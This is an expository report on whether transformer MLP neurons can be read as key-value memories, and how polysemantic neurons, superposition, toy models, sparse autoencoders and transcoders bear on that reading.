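# Superposition and polysemantic neurons as a challenge to reading MLP neurons as keys

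## What does it mean to read a neuron as a key?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, how the network computes its output. Much of this research studies the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and especially its MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In 2021 Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed that each neuron in these layers has a key, which detects some pattern in the text, and a value, which the layer adds to its output when the key matches. If that is right, a researcher can understand a layer by labelling its neurons one at a time. The main objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more properties of the text than they have neurons, a condition called superposition.

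### The layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at each token position, which the blocks update as it passes through them, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this stream through a linear map and adding its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately.

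*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defined the MLP layer as two linear maps with a ReLU between them. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is one of the layer's hidden units, taken after the activation function. That model had 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and 512 dimensions in the residual stream, and four neurons per residual dimension is still a typical ratio.

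Leaving out bias terms, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

Here x is the residual vector with d entries, f is the activation function, and K and V are weight matrices with one row per neuron. Row i of K is the neuron's key k_i, its input weights. Row i of V is its value v_i, its output weights. Multiplying out gives a sum over the layer's d_m neurons:

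$$FF(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i$$

The memory coefficient m_i measures how well the input x matches key i. The layer takes the dot product of x with each key, sets negative results to zero if f is a ReLU, scales each value by its coefficient, and adds the scaled values. In the paper's illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its paired value favours the word "while".

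The name comes from an older kind of network, the key-value memory, which has the same formula except that f is a softmax, so the coefficients sum to one. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that the transformer's inventors had noted this resemblance before 2021, in an appendix to one version of their 2017 paper. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) used the resemblance to replace the MLP layer with a fixed set of key and value vectors in the attention layer.

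Many current models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors. The input's dot product with one vector passes through a smooth relative of ReLU, and the result is multiplied by the input's dot product with the other to give the neuron's coefficient. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) use plain neurons as a baseline for newer tools and write this layer, too, as a sum of weighted values. The "key" is now a pair of vectors and the coefficient can be negative, but the values work as before.

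Researchers mean different things by the key-value reading. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) distinguishes the per-neuron view of Geva's group from the per-layer view of Meng and colleagues, in which the layer's whole activation vector is the key and the output matrix maps it to a value. Polysemantic neurons are a much smaller problem for the per-layer view because it does not assign meanings to individual neurons. This report concerns the per-neuron view, which is still in common use. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, presents it as standard background.

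That view combines three claims, which need different kinds of support:

- (a) The layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors.
- (b) Each key detects a pattern that people can recognise.
- (c) The paired value predicts the token that follows that pattern.

Claim (a) is algebra. It holds for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training, so it is not evidence that a neuron means anything. Claims (b) and (c) are empirical. The activation function f gave a theoretical reason to hope for (b). Without it, the two weight matrices would collapse into one, which could be split into keys and values in infinitely many ways. Irie and colleagues make a similar remark about linear layers in general. Because f acts on each neuron separately, it makes the neurons a "privileged basis", a special set of axes. Elhage and colleagues expected this to encourage meaningful properties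 to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### The 2021 experiment

To test (b) and (c), Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer language model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, or 65,536 keys in total. The team picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each sampled key, they computed the memory coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training text (a three-word sentence has three prefixes) and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients.

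Graduate students in natural language processing read these lists, one student per key. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, described each one, and marked it as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one first-layer key activated on prefixes ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns were more often semantic. The prefixes for one key in the last layer all concerned television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

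The team also ran a test without human labels. They deleted one token at a time from the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 keys and measured how the key's coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which fits the shift away from shallow patterns.

For claim (c), the team multiplied each value vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token scores, which gave a ranking of the vocabulary for each neuron. They then checked how often the top-ranked token matched the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the key. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000.

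The 3.5% agreement rate is far higher than a random draw would give, but it is still only about one neuron in 29, and always guessing "the" would also beat a random draw by orders of magnitude. Better support comes from the 100 values with the most confident top token, 97 of which are in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted token. Some of these neurons fit the theory very well. One value in layer 15 favours "part", and 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". The low agreement in early layers may be due more to the method than to the neurons, since the method assumes that early layers write in the same vector space as the final output.

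A year later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, loosened claim (c). Annotators looked for common themes, such as drinks or adverbs, among the 30 top-ranked tokens for each sampled value. In the same WikiText model, 55.1% of these tokens belonged to some theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors of matching mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The themes appeared in all layers, so the researchers concluded that values promote general concepts rather than particular next tokens. They also found that turning on ten hand-picked values with safe or polite themes cut the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 on a difficult set of prompts from 58.5% to 30.8%, though it made the text somewhat less fluent. These results are good evidence that single value vectors have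 readable effects, but they don't show what activates the neurons.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The evidence for claim (b) comes entirely from the prefixes that activate each neuron most strongly. Geva and colleagues also ran 4,000 prefixes from held-out text through the model and found that a typical one activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. If the same holds for the training text, an average neuron is active on more than ten million prefixes, and the annotators saw 25 of them. A label that fits those 25 might describe what activates the neuron in general or only what activates it most strongly.

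Even in this favourable sample the typical key had several patterns, which the original conjecture allowed for by saying that a key captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)". How far this wording weakens the idea of a key as a pattern detector depends on how closely the patterns are related. One key in layer 5, which the paper lists in full, has two patterns, prefixes that end with the word "press" and prefixes about the news media. The first group includes players who press buttons in video games, press conferences, and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, so the neuron could be called either a simple word detector or a neuron with three meanings. Two of the three unlabelled prefixes end in "switched", but a pattern needed at least three prefixes to count.

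The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists the 3.6 patterns per key among observations of neurons with mixed meanings. This seems a little hasty, because the annotators did not have to say whether a key's patterns were unrelated, and a word and its usual topic would count as two patterns.

The 2021 study reports no comparison with random directions, which matters because people are good at finding patterns. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given unit of the language model BERT. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. One unit's top sentences were questions about the meaning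 of songs when they came from Quora, and descriptions of historical events with dates when they came from Wikipedia.

However, these units were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not MLP neurons. There is no strong reason to expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions, so the tie between them does not directly apply to MLP neurons. The 14% figure even supports Geva's group, because it makes it unlikely that all 160 of their keys showed patterns by accident. The warning about method still applies, since top examples from a single corpus, such as WikiText-103, can look coherent without showing what a unit represents in general.

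The layer's output is also hard to trace to individual neurons. In at least about 68% of the held-out examples, the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every value in the layer. Among the cases where some value did agree, 60% involved a very common word such as "the" or "of", and 43% had a prefix of fewer than five tokens. This is consistent with claim (a), since the top-ranked token of a sum can easily differ from that of every term. But even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to add up the contributions of hundreds of active neurons.

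Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a much harder time with MLP neurons in the same year. They reported "limited success" in finding interpretable ones, apart from some early in the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. By February 2023, an update to their paper described MLP neurons as "typically uninterpretable". The disagreement is probably partly about standards, since it is easier to find some pattern among the examples that activate a neuron most strongly than to form a hypothesis that holds across its whole range of activations.

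### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A single neuron is the simplest such direction. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one kind of input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the standard example in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron in that model responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images the researchers generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle quality shared by cats and cars.

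A neuron counts as polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads from many angles, but it counts as detecting one thing because they are all dog heads. Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem because they make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

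Such neurons put claim (b) at risk, while claim (a) is true whatever the neurons respond to. If a key responds to both cats and cars, labelling it means listing everything that activates it, and the 25 strongest examples may all show the same trigger. This also weakens claim (c), because the neuron has many possible triggers but only one value. Whichever trigger is present, the layer adds the same vector, and only its strength varies. That vector may well have a readable theme of its own, as the 2022 results suggest, but it does not distinguish cats from cars, so later layers would have to get that information from the other neurons active at the same time.

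## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks whose features they knew exactly because they had generated the data.

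### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when it is present. Neuron 1 computes h₁ = A + C, and neuron 2 computes h₂ = B + C.

"A" and "C" would both be poor labels for neuron 1. The neuron fires whenever A or C is present, which happens in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of inputs. A and C are each present in 1% of inputs, so either label would be right for only about 50% of the neuron's firings.

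Both neurons together allow a much better reading:

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1) = \text{ReLU}(A + B + 2C - 1)$$

If A or B is present alone, the result is zero. If C is present, the result is at least 1. The result is misleading only when A and B are both present without C, which happens in about one input in 10,000. So when the result is positive, C is present about 99% of the time. A neuron in a later layer could compute it with two equal input weights and a bias of −1.

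The same two neurons also encode A and B. Since h₁ − h₂ = A − B, the expression ReLU(h₁ − h₂) is positive only when A is present and B is not. It gives no false positives and misses only the 1% of A's appearances that coincide with B. The code works this well because the features are rare. If each were present half the time, the expression would miss half of A's appearances.

### Why a network would share neurons

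Real layers have thousands of neurons, which makes sharing easier. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network gives its features such directions, each feature that is present looks like a slight activation of many others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because few are active at once. A nonlinearity can then remove the interference that remains, as the −1 and the ReLU did in the example.

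A network needs a nonlinearity to benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions. A purely linear network does best by keeping only one feature per dimension. With a ReLU on the output, the number of features stored depends on sparsity, or how often each feature is absent. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

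A layer can hold fewer features than the exponential count of directions suggests. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, imply that at a fixed level of sparsity the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio can still be large if the features are rare enough, and language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have information about several of them, though their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

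The activation function gives single neurons a special status, called a privileged basis, which works against features sharing neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, the layer can apply a nonlinear operation to that feature alone, such as ignoring it below a threshold. In a shared neuron, the function acts on a mixture of features. This favors lining features up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it. Interference between two features in a shared neuron matters most when both are present, which almost never happens if both are rare, so the benefit of representing extra features can easily outweigh the harm.

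### Toy models of an MLP layer

Two of the toy models show this trade-off in layers with ReLU neurons. One compresses ten features into five neurons and then reconstructs them. The features differ in importance, so errors on some count more than errors on others. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each solution they showed and picked the network with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
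|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | 5 | none |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature has its own pair of neurons |

As features become rarer, the neurons change from monosemantic to polysemantic, and the network represents more features. Between 20% and 50%, the shared neurons use essentially the code from the worked example, with one feature on each neuron alone and a third on both. The last code has room for all ten features because five neurons form ten pairs.

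The researchers point out that this model has a weakness, because reconstruction does not require a ReLU in the hidden layer and the network uses one only when necessary. They therefore trained another model to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. This requires a nonlinearity, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. The model also has separate input and output weights, like the keys and values of a real MLP layer.

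When each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic; at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic; and at 0.1%, all of them were. As features became rarer, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic longest. The network still computed useful approximations, so superposition can be a way of computing with features as well as storing them.

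The intermediate cases matter most for reading neurons as keys. Many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large input weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. The primary feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, while a mixture of features causes the weaker ones. Suppose neuron 1 in the worked example computed A + 0.3C. C alone would still cause about half of its firings, but always at a strength of 0.3, so a list of the strongest examples would never include them. Geva's annotators saw only the top 25 prefixes for each key, so they would have had little chance of noticing a secondary feature. The patterns they found could all be real and still leave out much of what activates the neurons.

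Elhage and colleagues also found features that share a neuron unequally, which makes it harder to pair keys with values. In their illustration, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature's own output is correct, because 2 × ½ = 1 either way. But when the first feature has the value 1, the neuron also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the second feature's output, and another neuron has to suppress this error. A researcher who studied only this neuron would conclude from its strongest activations that it detects the first feature, and from its output weights that it mainly writes the second. Both observations would be accurate, but together they would suggest a link between the features that the rest of the network cancels.

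The researchers called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometry. They pointed to two observations that fit the theory. The share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 is higher in deeper layers, where features are probably rarer. In their experience, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are also often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer has to separate rare uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German.

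These are explanations of things they already knew, which is weaker support than a successful prediction. The second also seems to conflict with the clear word-level patterns that Geva's group found in early layers, though both could be right if those patterns were only the neurons' primary features.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons in image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention in machine learning to a 2016 paper. For language models, important early evidence came from the 2021 BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The output coordinates they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four sources of text. The coordinate that responded most strongly to Quora questions about songs and to dated events on Wikipedia responded most strongly in novels to sentences about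 characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

Their explanation is that sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and look alike. This explanation does not involve a shortage of neurons. The team also looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily with a coordinate's activation. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of the coordinate-word pairs they tested showed such a trend, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four sources. That is still far above chance, so some coordinates do carry a consistent signal.

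In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tested the neuron-by-neuron approach on a much larger scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and showed GPT-4 the five that most strongly activated each neuron. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of the neuron. To score it, the team had a model predict the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and compared the predictions with the real activations.

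The explanations captured over half the variance for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%). The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in deeper layers. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, though OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting".

Even the high scores may be inflated, because half of the excerpts used for scoring were again among those that activated the neuron most strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the best-scoring explanations by checking whether each neuron activated on all the text that fitted its explanation and on nothing else. The mean F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.56 out of a possible 1.

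The other 98% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. Some may have failed because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, but human explanations also scored low, so the explainer can't be the only cause. The method also asked for one short description per neuron, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this produces vague generalisations when a neuron has several distinct triggers. It instead sorts the triggers into groups and describes each group separately. OpenAI suggested that a neuron might be hard to describe briefly because it represents many concepts, or because it represents a single concept for which people have no word.

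Some measures of polysemanticity are too loose to show that a neuron responds to unrelated things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active neurons for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of 30% would already overlap by 30% on average. Both classes are also about films, so a neuron that responded only to film reviews would count as polysemantic.

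In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used a method closer to the worked example. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some property. A sparse probe may use only a few neurons, and one is enough if it cleanly detects the property. In the Pythia family of language models, the team found many polysemantic neurons, but probes could often recover a concept cleanly from a small combination of them. This was especially relevant in early layers, which combine tokens into larger units. "Social security", for example, means something quite different from "social" or "security". Superposition would predict these results, although a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

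Factual recall should be a good case for the key-value reading. Ideally, one neuron would have a key that matches "Michael Jordan" and a value that favours "basketball". In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes. Because many people share a first name or a surname, the model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can look up the sport. The team traced this process to five early MLP layers. These layers could still recall the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names when extracted from the model, and a linear projection could read the sport from their output.

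But the researchers could not explain how the neurons produced that output. The lookup was spread over several layers, and they could not localise it to particular neurons. They concluded that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal, and recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its output.

This is strong evidence against a simple scheme with one neuron per fact, at least for these facts in this model. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because memorised facts may have no meaningful intermediate features that could be in superposition.

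### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity describes what a neuron responds to, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that labels for individual neurons cannot establish superposition. To do that, researchers must recover more features from a layer's activations than the layer has neurons. None of the studies of language models described above did this. Other causes remain possible, and they have different consequences for reading neurons as keys.

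One reason is that a layer's features can lie along axes other than its neurons, even when it has enough neurons to represent them all. To multiply two numbers x and y, for example, a layer can approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Its neurons will respond to both x and y, even though there are only two features to represent. Here the neurons are the wrong set of keys, but rotating the axes would give a clean set that is no larger. Whether the neurons are polysemantic is partly a matter of perspective, since one could also say that the layer's features are x + y and x − y.

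A neuron can also come to represent two features by chance. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on this "incidental" polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens existing matches, and if it also favours sparse activity, the neuron can end up with both features while other neurons go unused.

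With n features and m neurons, any two features have the same best-matching neuron with probability 1/m. In a simple model where hidden units can be negative, about half of these collisions survive, those in which one feature pushes the unit up and the other pushes it down. That gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, this is about 64 neurons out of 256, but only about 4 out of 4,096. The estimate applies only loosely to MLP layers, because a ReLU neuron cannot be negative and the model assumes that features never occur together. If chance collisions were the main cause, the key reading would need only a modest repair, because most neurons would have one key and the rest would need a label that lists two.

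A neuron may also have a single key that researchers have misdescribed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that studies of polysemantic neurons have overlooked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may detect the word "bank" rather than two separate concepts.

Superposition is a much bigger problem for reading neurons as keys than any of these. If a layer has more features than neurons, neither relabelling the neurons nor rotating the axes can give every feature its own neuron or axis. The keys would have to be directions that each involve several neurons, and there would be more keys than neurons. Superposition is probably a major cause of polysemantic neurons in language models, because language has many rare features and small groups of neurons often identify a concept better than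 any single neuron in the group. Researchers who accept this explanation have therefore tried to learn a larger set of directions from the activations, an approach known as dictionary learning.

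## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders re-describe an MLP layer?

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train a model without it, find an ordinary model's features after training, or train a model with less superposition and then decode what remains. The second approach means looking for an "overcomplete" set of directions, one with more directions than the layer has neurons.

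In the toy models, penalizing neuron activity removed superposition but led to larger errors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Anthropic researchers tried to train language models without superposition and gave up. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

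Training a language model to predict the next token can favor polysemantic neurons, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly but the rest of the time can do no better than assign equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

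### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken's team therefore looked for features in an ordinary model, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. For an activation vector x, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here f_i is the activation of feature i. The encoder vector e_i is the direction that switches the feature on, the decoder vector d_i is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction, and the b terms are learned constants. Training minimises

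$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from few features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Because the SAE trains on squared error instead of next-token prediction, it avoids the incentive for polysemantic units shown in the calculation above.

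The team applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096, which they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. They avoided more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because these might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

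An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the MLP layer computed them, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to replace neurons as the layer's keys. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps to activate a feature after it. English surnames might have the same effect. In another sentence the Polish surname might have none, because the result depends on which neurons the rest of the input has switched on, so the researcher would have to test one input after another.

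### The transcoder as a wider key-value memory

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different training target. It takes the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\, z(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors and the columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors. The last term is again the sum of the feature activations. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features per residual stream dimension, or about eight per neuron.

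Apart from the bias terms, this is the formula Geva's group wrote for the MLP layer. Each encoder vector is a key and each decoder vector is a value, so a transcoder is also a key-value memory, but wider and more sparsely active than the original layer. Researchers who use a transcoder still interpret the layer as a key-value memory, but they treat the transcoder's encoder vectors as the keys instead of the model's own neurons.

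The two-neuron example shows what this can achieve. Neuron 1 computed A + C and neuron 2 computed B + C. If their values are v₁ and v₂, the layer's output is

$$(A + C)\,v_1 + (B + C)\,v_2 = A\,v_1 + B\,v_2 + C\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

The right-hand side is a transcoder with three features, if the layer's input represents A, B and C along separate directions that the encoder vectors can read. The decoder vectors are v₁, v₂ and v₁ + v₂. Both descriptions give exactly the same output for every combination of A, B and C, so they have the same reconstruction error. The transcoder has a lower sparsity penalty when only C is present, because one feature is active instead of two neurons. When only A or only B is present, each description has one active unit.

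This makes the choice of keys depend on a preference for sparse descriptions, which is reasonable but can go wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that SAEs model what a network represents, whereas transcoders model what it computes and can match its outputs through a different mechanism. In Olah's example, a layer took the absolute value of each input number separately, and one input made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input because this let it use fewer active features, although the original layer treated the input like any other.

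### Linking features across layers

The main attraction of transcoders is that they make it easy to calculate how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. Each earlier layer adds its output to the residual stream that the later layer reads. Let e′ be the encoder vector of the later feature. If a transcoder closely approximates an earlier MLP layer, that layer's contribution to the later feature, leaving out the constant bias, is

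$$e' \cdot MLP(x) \approx e' \cdot \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i = \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e')$$

Feature i therefore contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later encoder vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

For example, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), so feature C has the decoder vector (1, 1). Let a later feature have the encoder vector (1, 1) and a bias of −1, like the later neuron that detected C in the original example. Its fixed links are 1 from A, 1 from B and 2 from C. If C has an activation of 1, it contributes 1 × 2 = 2, and the later feature has an activation of 1 after the bias. If only A is present, it contributes 1, which the bias cancels. C has the largest link, so it matters most to the later feature. In terms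 of neurons, the same later feature has two equal links, both from neurons that respond to mixtures of features.

The formula works just as well for ordinary neurons in a ReLU layer, with the memory coefficient as the activation and the dot product of a value and a later key as the link. Transcoders might offer units that are easier to interpret and fewer active units to consider.

The calculation also leaves out the later feature's ReLU, so it applies only when that feature is active, and it treats the normalisation step before each layer as multiplication by a constant. For links that pass through an attention layer, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern (how much each token position draws on each other position) as fixed and trace only the information moved between positions.

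The same idea gives a quick way to see what a feature detects. A "de-embedding" is the list of dot products between a feature's encoder vector and the original vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and the researchers concluded that it generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is probably too narrow, since "chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and another top token, "oglu", is Turkish. De-embeddings miss whatever reaches a feature through other layers, so they should work best early in the model.

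### How well the first transcoders worked

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in several ways, including a blind test on one layer of Pythia-410M. A rater looked at the text that most strongly activated each of 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the layer's inputs.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
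| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in samples this size could easily be chance. More interestingly, 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with only six of the transcoder's. The test has the same weakness as the 2021 study of neurons, because looking only at a feature's strongest activations can hide its other meanings.

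To measure faithfulness, the team replaced one MLP layer's output with that of a transcoder or an SAE and recorded how much the model's next-token loss rose. They tested transcoders and SAEs of varying sparsity on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, the team tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

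The researchers also tried to identify features without looking at the text that activated them. They traced the strongest contributions to one feature in the ninth layer of GPT2-small on an input they could not see. The current token activated first-layer features whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. Earlier tokens activated features for an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973. The researchers guessed that the feature detects semicolons in citations, and the hidden text contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

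This is better evidence than a label based on top examples, because the researchers made a prediction before checking it. The method didn't always get the details right. In another blind study, they predicted a feature for past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but the strongest examples were all forms of "caught".

The comparison most relevant to neurons used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found that GPT2-small's eleventh MLP layer is important for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons and its transcoder features by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts. They then kept only the top units from each list and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to the starting year and earlier ones.

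With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered its score, because that feature raised the probability of all years about equally. Without it, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that took many more neurons. The full transcoder did not match the original layer. The comparison slightly favors transcoders, because the team removed a bad feature after seeing its effect but did not look for bad neurons. The bad feature shows that high variance is a poor guide to usefulness, so the ranking may also have understated how well the neurons can do.

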